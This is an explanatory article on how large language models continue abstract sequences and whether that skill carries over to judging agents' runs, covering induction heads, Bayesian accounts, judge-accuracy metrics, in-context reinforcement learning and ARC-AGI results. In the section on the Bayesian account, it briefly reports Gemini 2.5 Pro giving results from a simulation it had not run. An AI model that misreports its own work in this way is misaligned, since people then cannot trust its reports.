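# Large language models as pattern reasoners and as judges of what agents do

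## What pattern reasoning and the evaluation of agents are

Pattern reasoning is the ability to find the rule behind a sequence and continue it. A person uses it to continue 2, 4, 8, 16 with 32. A large language model (LLM), the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also uses it when it completes a string of symbols that follows a rule it has not seen before. *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues, 2023) tested how well LLMs do this with several kinds of abstract sequence.

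An agent is a system that repeatedly observes a situation, acts on it and observes the result. Warehouse robots and LLMs that operate web browsers are both agents. Evaluating an agent means reviewing the record of what it did and deciding whether its actions were good. Developers need these evaluations to train agents and to catch them misbehaving, but the records are long. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of training methods for LLM agents, a typical attempt at a task takes 10 to more than 100 turns. In one programming set-up it cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), about the length of a novel.

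The record of an agent's actions is a sequence, so a model that can continue sequences might also be able to judge agents. We call this the transfer hypothesis.

### Predicting the next token

An LLM reads and writes text as tokens, whose boundaries are not always where a reader would expect. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, note that GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". GPT-3 takes the number 940 as one token but splits 941 into 9 and 41, which partly explains its trouble with long sums.

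During training the network sees a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights so that the token that did come next becomes more probable. Repeated over trillions of tokens, this yields a model of whole sequences, because the probability of a sequence x made of tokens s₁ to sₙ is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

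p(x) = ∏ᵢ p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

The bar means "given". If a model gives the first of three tokens probability 0.2, the second 0.5 given the first, and the third 0.9 given the first two, the sequence has probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09. To continue a sequence, the software around the model supplies the opening tokens as a prompt, then repeatedly picks a likely next token and adds it to the end.

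A model could complete some pattern reasoning tasks by recall alone. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now called Blockhead, that answers every possible question by looking up a stored reply. Millière and Buckner treat this kind of lookup as the first explanation of LLMs' behavior to rule out. They conclude that LLMs sometimes repeat their training text but can also blend patterns from it into new outputs. Tests of pattern reasoning therefore need sequences that the training text is unlikely to contain.

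### How models learn from the prompt

If a prompt contains the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", GPT-3's most probable next word is "Polish". The prompt doesn't state that the task is to name nationalities, and the model's weights don't change. This ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. A prompt with a few worked examples is few-shot, and one with none is zero-shot.

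Researchers have two main accounts of how it works. One describes machinery inside the network. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found pairs of attention heads that complete repeated patterns. Attention heads are the components that let a model draw on earlier tokens while it processes the current one. The first head in a pair copies into each position some information about the token just before it. The second, which they named the induction head, uses that information to find where the current token occurred earlier, and makes the token that followed it there more probable now. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the induction head makes "sat" more probable. Because this works whatever the two tokens are, the mechanism can repeat pairs that never appeared together before the current text.

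Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, including looser versions that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, might account for most in-context learning. They followed 34 models through training and saw the heads form at the same time as the models suddenly got better at predicting tokens late in a text. In small models, disabling the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. They acknowledged that their evidence for large models was only correlational.

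Later experiments have produced mixed evidence for the claim. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on predicting made-up token sequences. Disabling induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance and made a 3-billion-parameter model much worse, while disabling the same number of other heads did little harm. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) found a different result on natural-language tasks. It compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, whose activity encodes the task that the examples have in common. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the strongest function vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, but removing function vector heads lowered it a lot.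 The paper attributes much of its disagreement with Olsson and colleagues to their metric, which was how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. That metric does not closely track few-shot accuracy.

Many function vector heads began training as induction heads, but the reverse never happened. Yin and Steinhardt's largest model had 7 billion parameters, so their results don't establish what happens in the largest systems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes the mechanism as more complex in larger models but based on the same principle of retrieving tokens by matching repeated stretches of context.

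The other account is statistical. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that a document usually keeps to one theme or format. To predict its next word well, a model has to work out which one. They call this hidden theme a concept, and they write the model's prediction as an average over all the concepts it might be dealing with:

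p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The second factor is the weight that the prompt gives a concept. Each new example multiplies the weight of a wrong concept, relative to the right one, by a factor that is below one on average, so with enough examples the wrong concepts lose nearly all their weight and the right one determines the output. After the Einstein and Gandhi examples, the remaining concept is "name, then nationality". Xie and colleagues proved this for artificial training text generated by a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes, provided that the concepts differ enough from one another. They also trained small networks on such text and observed in-context learning. The proof does not cover training text from the real internet, and *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) cautions that it is not a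 theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language.

Real LLMs update roughly as Bayes' rule requires, though this depends on how they are run. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, gave models dice rolls and other random data whose odds shifted over time. The models' estimates resembled Bayesian ones, except that older evidence counted for less and less. Such discounting would be sensible when conditions change, but it would be a problem for a model judging a long record if the decisive mistake came early.

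Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared LLMs with an exact Bayesian calculation in a game of twenty questions about animals and in an invented world of proteins to classify. Models that had to answer immediately drifted far from the correct probabilities after a few pieces of evidence. When newer models could write out intermediate reasoning steps first, they came close to the exact answer in the simpler protein worlds. In harder worlds, where no formula gives the answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as the method needed but reported results from a simulation it had not run. When given a tool for running code, it ran the simulation and matched the exact method.

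The two accounts can both be true, since one describes the parts and the other describes what the parts compute. For example, older language models guessed the next word from counts of short word sequences, and combined counts for sequences of different lengths to handle those they had rarely or never seen. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) shows that induction heads can combine counts in a similar way.

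### Agents, runs and credit

In a simple example, a robot stands on square 4 of a corridor of ten squares, numbered 1 to 10, with a charger on square 10. At each step it can go right, go left or wait.

The state is the square the robot stands on. A transition is one step with what lies on either side of it, such as "square 4, right, square 5". A run (papers often say "trajectory") is the whole recorded sequence from start to finish. Here is one:

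right, right, left, right, right, right, right, right

It takes the robot to square 6, back to 5, and then on to the charger, in eight steps when six would have been enough. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. Its reward is a number that measures how well it does, here 1 for the step that reaches the charger and 0 for every other step.

Reward arrives only at the end, but value can guide the agent before then. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines the value of a state as the total reward an agent can expect from there on under its policy, usually with later rewards counting for less. Suppose each step of delay shrinks the reward by a tenth and the robot's policy is always to go right. Square 9 then has value 1, because the next step earns the reward. Square 5 has value 0.66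 and square 4 has value 0.59.

Actions have values too. On square 6, where the robot in the example slips, going right has a value of 0.73. Going left and then heading right again has a value of 0.59, so the slip lowers the value by 0.14. Robotics researchers often use the share of the task completed instead of value, since it is easier to determine. By that measure, the robot is halfway when it reaches square 7.

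Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions caused a success or a failure. Marvin Minsky described it in 1961. The simplest method gives every action in a run the same credit. In the corridor, this rewards the steps left as much as the steps right, because the run ended at the charger. Conversely, Zhang points out that when an LLM agent fails because of one wrong tool call at turn 3, the dozens of correct actions that followed receive the same penalty.

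A judge here is a language model asked to evaluate an agent's action or its whole run. In *Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2024) asked whether the knowledge in an LLM could serve as a starting point for credit assignment. Most earlier work had used LLMs to plan or explore, but they used one as a critic. The critic reads a description of the task and a single transition, then answers yes or no to whether the action made progress.

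### Three routes from continuing a run to judging it

Prediction is the most direct method. A model that has learned what competent agents do can flag the moments when an agent does something else. Suppose that, at each step in the corridor, a model gives "right" a probability of 0.9, "left" 0.05 and "wait" 0.05. The standard measure of surprise is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability, in bits. A step right has a surprise of 0.15 bits, and a step left has 4.3. An alarm set at 3 bits goes off once in the example run, at the mistaken third step.

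We can score the whole run with the same numbers. Seven steps to the right and one to the left add up to 5.4 bits, or 0.67 bits a step. Researchers often convert this average into perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average and comes to about 1.6 here. A run with no slip would have a perplexity of 1.1.

A second way to judge a run is by the rule or goal behind it. If a model can infer what an agent is trying to do, it can check each action against that aim. Suppose the charger is equally likely to be at either end of the corridor, and a competent robot steps towards it with probability 0.9 and away from it with probability 0.05. Each step right multiplies the odds on the right-hand end, square 10, by 18, so after two steps they are 324 to 1. The step left brings them back to 18 to 1, a probability of 95 per cent, so the robot's goal is most likely square 10 and its last step was away from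 it. This applies the Bayesian account of in-context learning to behaviour, with goals in place of concepts.

A judge that can rank states by their closeness to the goal can also score an action by the progress it makes, without needing a model of the agent. If each square has a score of a tenth of its number, a step right earns 0.1 and a step left loses 0.1. When an agent learns from these changes as extra reward, the best policy stays the same, provided that the extra reward for a step is always the new state's score minus the old state's and the agent does not discount later rewards. The robot cannot collect points by pacing back and forth, because it loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out.

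### Where predicting and judging come apart

If the charger in the corridor instead has no power until someone flips a switch on square 1, a robot that starts on square 4 is right to go left. A model without information about the switch assigns that step a low probability, interprets it as a move away from the likely goal, and scores it as lost progress. All three routes fail because the sequence leaves out the fact that makes the action good.

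A famous real case comes from the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo made a move that it estimated a human player would have only a 1-in-10,000 chance of making. That is 13.3 bits of surprise, far above any alarm threshold one might set. Gigaom's *AI Minute* credits the move with winning the game, and Lee called it creative and beautiful.

AlphaGo could find such a move because it did more than predict what experts would play. Google DeepMind describes one neural network that selects the next move and another that predicts the winner. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, reasons that the move must have had a very high estimated value to outweigh the tiny probability that a human would choose it. Without the estimate of who would win, a model of expert habits would give the best move of the match a low probability, as it would a blunder.

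Common actions can also be bad. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a chess program that learned from human games to predict the move a player of a given strength will make. To predict human play well, a program must also predict human errors. The researchers built a separate network to forecast when a player was about to make a large mistake. *Maia-2* (2024), which describes a later version, reports that all the models tested were worse at predicting poor moves than good ones, because strong moves are more certain and weak ones more random. A surprising move in chess is therefore more likely to be bad than an expected one, though some surprising moves are good and some expected moves are bad.

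Inferring an agent's goal from its actions can fail when the agent is faulty. If a robot's steering is wired backwards so that it always moves left, the odds calculation gives a rising probability that its goal is square 1, and every step passes the check. A judge therefore needs to get the goal from a source other than the agent's actions.

In a stricter version of the problem, even the task description does not help. Zhang proves that a written log can leave open whether an action helped or harmed. In an example with two buttons, a coin toss sets the conditions for each run. The agent can sense the result, but the log omits it. The agent presses button A on heads and button B on tails, and it always succeeds. In one world, A works every time and B works only on tails, so A is better by half a success per run on average. In another, B works every time and A works only on heads, so A is worse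 by the same amount. Both worlds produce identical logs, so no judge, human or machine, can tell them apart by reading. The only way to find out is to go back to the same situation and press the other button.

Most records are easier to judge than that one, but the example shows that a judge needs a standard, which may have to come from the instructions, a check on the outside world, or general knowledge that the model absorbed in training. Shanahan (2022) argued in *Talking About Large Language Models* that a bare LLM "is not in the business of making judgements", because it models which words are likely to follow which and has no access to anything outside the text to check them against. He allowed that a larger system built around the model could be different.

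When someone asks an LLM whether a step in an agent's run was a mistake, its answer is still a prediction of how a text containing that run and question would continue. If the training text included plenty of sound criticism, the prediction may be a sound verdict, but this has to be tested case by case.

A judge may favour answers that resemble what it would have written itself. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that nearly all the models it tested gave higher ratings to answers with lower perplexity, meaning those more predictable to the judge, whoever had written them. Later studies suggest that this familiarity explains less of judges' preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) measured correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference when judges compared answers in different languages, which would explain roughly a tenth to a sixth of the variation.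 In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges still favoured their own programming answers even among the answers most familiar to them. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no substantial effect of familiarity after allowing for the quality of the work and the strictness of the judge, although telling a judge who had written a text did change the score it gave. These experiments tested written answers and selections, so their results may not hold for judging agents' runs.

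### Measuring how good a judge is

Testing a judge means comparing its verdicts with reference answers, usually from people. For example, suppose the corridor robot takes 100 steps, of which 10 are mistakes. A judge flags 12 steps, and 6 of those are mistakes.

Precision is the share of the judge's flags that are right, here 6 out of 12, or 50 per cent. Recall is the share of the real mistakes that it finds, here 6 out of 10, or 60 per cent. A judge can raise precision but lower recall by flagging almost nothing, or do the reverse by flagging almost everything, so the two should be reported together. Both also depend on what counts as a positive verdict. In the corridor example, a positive is a mistake. When Pignatelli and colleagues tested their critic of single transitions, a positive was the achievement of a subgoal, so a false positive meant that the LLM reported an achievement where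 the human annotator did not.

The base rate is how common each right answer is in the test set. The judge above gives the correct verdict on 90 of the 100 steps, but so would a judge that never flags anything. Precision also depends on the base rate. If the judge's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same, its precision rises to 90 per cent on a test set in which half the steps are mistakes and drops to about 8 per cent on one in which 1 step in 100 is a mistake.

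Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. If pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by luck, given how often each uses each label, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means full agreement. For the judge that flags 12 steps, pₒ is 0.90 and pₑ is 0.804, which gives a kappa of 0.49. For the judge that never flags anything, pₒ and pₑ are both 0.90, so kappa is 0.

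Agreement between people also needs to be corrected for chance. For his survey, Zhang had two researchers independently answer six yes-or-no questions about each of the same 42 papers. They agreed on 88.5 per cent of the 252 answers. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.54 to 0.91 across the six questions.

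## Completing abstract sequences in the 2023 "general pattern machines" experiments

In their 2023 experiments, Mirchandani and colleagues at Stanford University and Google DeepMind used existing language models with no extra training. Most were from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, and text-davinci-003, a late model in that family, usually did best. There were three kinds of task: applying a rule to a new input, continuing a curve or a movement, and producing a better attempt at a task than any in the prompt.

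### Finding the rule between inputs and outputs

One of the simplest prompts is a string of digits that contains three worked examples and an unfinished fourth. A comma separates each input from its output, and a semicolon ends each worked example. The first two digits swap places and the third disappears, so 5 3 0 becomes 3 5, 7 6 1 becomes 6 7, and 9 2 3 becomes 2 9. The prompt ends with the input 4 8 5 and a comma, and the model has to supply the correct output, 8 4.

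The examples don't determine a single rule. All three outputs happen to be in ascending order, so the rule "drop the third digit and sort the other two" also fits them, and it gives 4 8. To produce 8 4, a model has to use a rule based on the digits' positions rather than their sizes. All rule induction has this difficulty, because a handful of examples always fits more than one rule.

For harder rules, the researchers used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 800 puzzles made of small grids. In each puzzle, the solver sees about three pairs of input and output grids and must produce the output for a new input. In one puzzle, four digits in the middle of a 4 by 4 grid move out to its corners. The researchers wrote each grid as rows of digits, turning the whole puzzle into one long string, and the model had to write the answer digit by digit. Cells that touch vertically in the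 grid are some distance apart in the string, so the model also had to connect symbols across rows.

text-davinci-003 solved 85 of the 800 puzzles. GPT-4 solved 77, Google's PaLM 42 and the older text-davinci-001 only 11. Some systems that people had engineered for the puzzles did worse, including one that solved 32, but a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written grid operations solved 130. Later models do far better, as the next section describes.

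Weak models solve almost none of ARC, and copies of its puzzles may have been in the training text, so Mirchandani and colleagues also generated problems by chaining simple operations such as reverse, swap, repeat and remove. The worked example above is one of these, with two operations on three symbols. The longest had 32 symbols and 31 operations. Averaged over all lengths and chains, text-davinci-003 was right 75 per cent of the time, PaLM 74 per cent and the smallest model, text-ada-001, 39 per cent.

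### Tokenisation and the random-token control

Formatting had hidden some of this ability. Many language models had scored at or near zero on ARC in BIG-Bench, a widely used collection of tests. Mirchandani and colleagues traced this to BIG-Bench writing the grids without spaces between the digits. Suppose the rule is to swap neighbouring digits, the example is 8686 → 6868 and the new input is 7979. A tokeniser that groups digits in pairs turns the example into 86 86 → 68 68 and the input into 79 79. The swap then happens inside the tokens, and nothing in the prompt connects 79 with 97. Putting a space before every digit gives each digit its own token, so the swap appears as a change in the order of the tokens.

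The researchers then replaced the digits with tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. In one such alphabet, 8 became "falls" and 6 became "+#", so the example above became "falls +# falls +#, +# falls +# falls". The rule is the same, but whatever the model had learned about digits no longer helps. Averaged over five random alphabets, text-davinci-003 solved 44 of the 800 grid puzzles, about half its score with digits. On the generated rules, its accuracy fell from 75 to 58 per cent.

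This control rules out memorisation and the symbols' meanings as explanations for the remaining successes. Any ARC solutions the model had memorised from its training text would have been in digits, so it couldn't simply recite them in an alphabet the researchers made up later. It also couldn't rely on what the symbols mean, such as 6 being less than 8. In the worked example, the rival rule about ascending order no longer applies, since "falls" is neither larger nor smaller than "+#". The remaining successes most likely come from tracking how the symbols are arranged.

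Random tokens also lowered the model's score on newly generated problems, whose answers it could not have memorised, so the loss of half its ARC score should not be attributed to memorisation. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the greatest length, 32 symbols. For comparison, it includes DreamCoder, which searches for a short program to fit the examples. The researchers ran DreamCoder once with the exact operations used to create the problems and once with general-purpose list operations.

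| Operations chained | text-davinci-003, digits | text-davinci-003, random tokens | DreamCoder, exact operations | DreamCoder, general operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 74 | 40 | 96 | 66 |
| 3 | 32 | 13 | 41 | 6 |
| 7 | 14 | 8 | 24 | 3 |
| 15 | 12 | 9 | 26 | 5 |
| 31 | 22 | 12 | 37 | 11 |

With no operations, the task is to copy the input. The model did this perfectly with digits but failed 17 times in 100 with random tokens. Random tokens are evidently harder to handle even when there is no rule to find, so the scores on them probably understate how well the model finds rules. The table also shows that, despite the 75 per cent average, the model was right less than a third of the time with three or more operations on long sequences. It still beat DreamCoder when DreamCoder was given general operations, but lost when DreamCoder was given the exact ones.

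Mirchandani and colleagues also tested an 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM on invented tokens that it had never encountered. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, so they created the tokens by generating random lists with about the same average and spread as the real ones. The test problems were simple, such as completing 7 8 8 after the examples 3 4 4 3 and 5 6 6 5. The model did about as well with the invented tokens as with real ones, but worse when the researchers doubled the spread of the numbers. The test of judgement described in a later section had no such control.

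### Continuing curves and movements

For curves, the researchers sampled a function such as f(x) = a·sin(bx) and rounded its values to whole numbers between 0 and 100, each of which fits in a single token. Several models continued the wave almost perfectly, especially when the prompt contained five periods instead of three.

A plain sine wave repeats, so a model can continue it by copying. Copying doesn't work for the other two functions in the test, a wave whose swings keep growing and one whose swings keep shrinking. The growing wave soon leaves the range of values in the prompt, and the model has to extend the trend as well as the shape. text-davinci-003 could extrapolate these waves too, and larger models and longer prompts generally gave lower errors.

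The method also worked, though less precisely, on the movements of a robot arm. People guided the arm by hand to sweep a table, producing 30 recordings of 20 to 30 seconds each. About three times a second, the researchers recorded the position and orientation of the arm's tip as seven whole numbers. They gave models the first two-thirds of a recording and compared their continuations with the rest. text-davinci-003 had the lowest error and the least variation. In a second task, the prompt contained two loops from a whiteboard drawing, and the model had to supply a third. It generally got the overall shape right but had trouble with fine detail.

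### Asking for a better run

The third group of experiments, which the researchers called "sequence improvement", comes closest to evaluating agents because the sequences are runs with their rewards attached. Each line of the prompt contains one run, starting with its total reward. The researchers sorted the lines from lowest to highest reward and ended the prompt with a reward higher than any before it. The model then wrote a run to match that reward.

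In the marker-in-cup task, a robot arm has to bring a marker to a cup. The prompt contained four runs that followed the right path but stopped 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the way, with rewards of roughly 70 to 90. The last line gave only "100:" and a starting position. text-davinci-003 could, to an extent, produce a run that went further than the others and scored above 90. The researchers tested 11 goal positions, with the runs sorted or shuffled, and with or without the reward labels. They concluded that a visible pattern across the runs was crucial.

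That pattern may explain most of the result. A reader who didn't know what the rewards meant could notice that each run goes a little further than the last and continue the series with one that goes further still, much as with the growing wave.

The pattern was harder to see on a 9 by 9 grid. The agent started in the centre and had 20 steps to approach a goal in an unknown position, for a reward of 100 minus 10 times its final distance from the goal. The prompt began with 20 random runs with rewards between 6 and 78, and the models could not write a better run from these alone. The researchers then let the model act in the grid, adding each new run to the prompt with its actual reward and asking for a run that would match the best reward so far plus a random bonus of up to 20. text-davinci-003 consistently found the goal within 50 attempts, while some smaller models tended to stick to the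 mediocre behaviour in the prompt.

CartPole is a standard exercise in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole from falling over. One line of the prompt began "52: 40 50, 1, 40 54, 2". This records a run in which the pole stayed up for 52 steps. Its angle and speed started at 40 and 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the cart went left (1) and then right (2). Runs were limited to 200 steps, and the first 100 runs were random. Over the next 100, the models kept the pole up for longer on average, and text-davinci-003 came to balance it by rocking the cart back and forth. The choice of symbols mattered here too. The actions are labelled 1 and 2 because in early trials the models seemed to default to any action labelled 0.

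In the last experiment, a person gave rewards by clicking whenever the robot arm moved in a helpful direction, as in clicker training for dogs. The model could use the clicks in its prompt to steer the arm to push an object.

In all of these tasks the reward came from outside the model, whether from a distance formula, a count of steps or a person's click. The model wrote actions and never had to score a run. In the notation of the previous section, the prompts asked for p(run | reward), while a judge has to supply p(reward | run). Bayes' rule connects the two:

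p(reward | run) ∝ p(run | reward) · p(reward)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so a perfect model of which runs go with which rewards would also be a perfect judge. Real LLMs may not be consistent in this way, so their ability to judge needs its own test. An obvious test would be to move the reward to the end of the line and have the model fill it in. Mirchandani and colleagues did not try this, so their experiments only suggest that an LLM judge might work.

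The researchers considered the approach unsuitable outside constrained laboratory settings. Querying a model for every number in every step was slow and expensive, and the grid and CartPole prompts had to fit into 1,024 tokens.

### Forecasting numbers since 2023

Also in 2023, Gruver and colleagues applied sequence completion to forecasting. Their method, LLMTime, writes a series of measurements as strings of digits, lets a language model continue the text and converts the continuation back into numbers. *Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) explains that the method can also use the model's token probabilities to produce a range of possible futures. According to *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026), GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 matched numerical methods trained for forecasting.

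Copying is enough to produce some good forecasts. *Context parroting* (2025) uses it as a baseline that finds the earlier stretch most like the latest values and repeats what came after it. An induction head does much the same with words. Chronos, a time-series model that often predicts chaotic systems by copying from its input, inspired this baseline. A convincing test of forecasting therefore needs cases in which copying fails.

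*WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) contains 37,665 tasks created from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. Each task gives the history of one quantity, such as the load on a server, and of the outside factors that influence it. At certain points the factors change and the quantity responds. The model has to forecast the response to one more change. In "Replay" tasks this change repeats an earlier one, and in "Novel" tasks it moves the factors outside the range in the history. The score is the percentage by which the model's forecast reduces the error of a naive forecast that repeats the last value.

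Two general-purpose LLMs scored highest, without any training for the task. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 70 per cent, ahead of the best specialised forecasting model at 64.5. Both did much better on Replay tasks, where Claude scored 84.8 per cent and Gemini 84.3, than on Novel tasks, where they scored 50.3 and 42.6. The tasks were hardest when several factors moved to new values together. Both LLMs scored 75 per cent when one factor did so, but only 19 and 15 per cent when five did, and a specialised model then scored higher. Longer histories helped, and Claude's score on Novel tasks rose from 24 per cent with the fewest past events to 58 per cent with the most.

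LLMs have improved a lot since the 2023 sine wave experiments, but extending a rule to new values is still much harder for them than reapplying it to old ones. They are also still slow. At their highest reasoning setting, the two LLMs took four to six minutes per series, while most of the specialised models took less than half a second.

LLMs do less well against systems designed to forecast from written instructions. One such system, described in *ChronoScribe* (2026), had an average percentage error of 25.5, compared with 50.9 for GPT-5.5, the most accurate of the directly prompted LLMs on that measure.

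### Learning from rewards in the prompt

The grid and CartPole experiments were early examples of in-context reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by using its earlier attempts and their rewards, which are included in the prompt.

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) argued in *Reward Is Enough* that LLMs already have this ability. After each attempt at a task, they added the attempt and its reward to the prompt and asked the model to try again. One task was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 solved 90 per cent of the problems at least once within 50 attempts, compared with 49 per cent when the researchers sampled separate answers and kept the best. Performance dropped when they removed the rewards.

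The rewards in this game came from GPT-4.1, under a different prompt. After each step of a solution, it rated from 0 to 3 how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24. Unlike in the 2023 experiments, a model scored the actions here, and its scores seem to have been useful. But the success rate measures the solutions, so it is only indirect evidence that the scores were accurate.

Sixteen months later, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) came to a very different conclusion in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*. They kept the attempts in the prompt but changed the rewards. In one version they flipped them, so that the best attempt had the worst score, and in others they made them random or deleted them. If the model were learning from rewards, flipping them should have wiped out the improvement. But on two sets of programming problems and on ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science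 experiments, the model improved almost as much as it did with true rewards. In a second test, all versions used the same past attempts. Out of 360 combinations of a model and a problem, 213 showed no improvement over having no past attempts, 133 improved but did no better with true rewards than with false ones, and only 14 depended on the rewards being right.

The models were mostly imitating. When the prompt included past programs without their rewards, 34 per cent of the new programs matched a past program, compared with 16 per cent when the prompt contained only the problem. Labelling every past program a failure barely reduced the copying, and telling the model to try something different had just as little effect. A program's position in the prompt had a larger effect. Moving the best program to the end raised the rate at which the model reproduced it from 3 to 13.2 per cent, while changing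 its reward shifted that rate by no more than 1.4 percentage points.

Shuffling the middle lines of the attempted programs, or inserting a token that stopped them from running, also barely changed the results, while attempts at a different problem made the results worse. This matters for judging agents because a model that gains as much from a scrambled run as from an intact one has probably not worked out which step led to which result.

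On ScienceWorld, Song and colleagues saw a drop without rewards, while Kwon and colleagues saw hardly any. Model size may partly explain the difference. Kwon and colleagues used a 9-billion-parameter model there, and none of their six models was among the largest available. Song and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini. In a 32-billion-parameter model, they also found that the attention of 29 per cent of the heads they examined varied with the reward attached to a response, compared with 5 per cent expected by chance. Kwon and colleagues agree that models take in the rewards, and dispute only how much this affects what the models do.

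Given the effect of position, sorting the runs from worst to best may also have helped in 2023 by putting the best run last, where a model is most likely to imitate it. Imitation can't be the full explanation, since text-davinci-003 went beyond the best run in the marker-in-cup task, though the runs in that task clearly showed the direction of improvement.

*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) applied something like the random-token control to rewards. A model chose repeatedly among three options that gave rewards of 75, 50 and 25. When the options had meaningless names such as "f4tjo5", Qwen3-32B's loss from bad choices was 16 per cent of the maximum possible, close to a standard algorithm's 15 per cent. When the researchers named the worst option "Highest" and the best one "Lowest", the loss rose to 79 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's loss rose less, from 15 to 27 per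 cent. Random symbols had halved the score on the grid puzzles, but they helped here because meaningful names could outweigh the evidence from the rewards.

Models also miss patterns they could easily use. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that models often settle early on a poor option unless prompted to explore. In *LatentGym* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash played a series of number-guessing games in which the answer was always one of the same three values. When the prompt didn't mention a pattern, the models kept starting new games with a generic binary search and ignored the answers from earlier games.

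LLMs get better results when they write a program to act in their place. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, had Gemini 3 Pro write policies in Python, ran them, and fed the results back for another round. The method matched or beat the best standard reinforcement learning algorithm in 15 of 19 environments. These included randomly generated grid worlds, which are unlikely to have been in the training text. The method did worse on simulated robots that need precise control of the force at each joint.

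*Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (Abu Hara, Murarri and Zito, 2026) returned to CartPole, with the limit now at 500 steps. In its method, a 20-billion-parameter LLM proposes settings for a simple controller. In a second call, the same LLM examines what happened when the controller ran and suggests a correction. The method found a perfect controller in all ten repetitions. It averaged 475 steps over all of training, compared with 258 for an earlier method that gave the model only the rewards.

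This second call is a kind of judge. In one version of the method, the researchers showed it the best, median and worst runs of a controller, and it tended to treat the worst as typical and repair a controller that already worked. This mistake accounted for 76.6 per cent of the cases in which a revision made CartPole performance worse. The researchers reduced the problem by showing only the median run, along with statistics on all the runs and an instruction to leave good controllers alone. They also tested every correction and discarded it if it lowered the reward. When they studied this last safeguard on its own, removing it cut the average reward on a similar pendulum task from about 380 to 141.

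## Working out unknown games in ARC-AGI, 2024 to 2026

The ARC grid puzzles from the 2023 experiments now have two successors. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs all three tests, calls the original ARC-AGI-1. In the first two versions, a model gets its evidence as pairs of grids. In the third, released in March 2026, it has to gather evidence by playing a game whose rules and goal it doesn't know.

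### The three versions

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. People need about 30 seconds to solve one of its puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report on the newest version. Language models made little progress for years. The foundation's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* records 0 per cent for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5 per cent for GPT-4o in 2024, on harder puzzles than the public ones that Mirchandani and colleagues used. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing.

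ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but several rules interact in one puzzle, so a solver may have to apply them in order or work out what a symbol stands for. People take about five minutes per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 contest scored 24 per cent at $0.20 per puzzle. The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an account of the results that the foundation announced on 4 December. The best commercial models score higher. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

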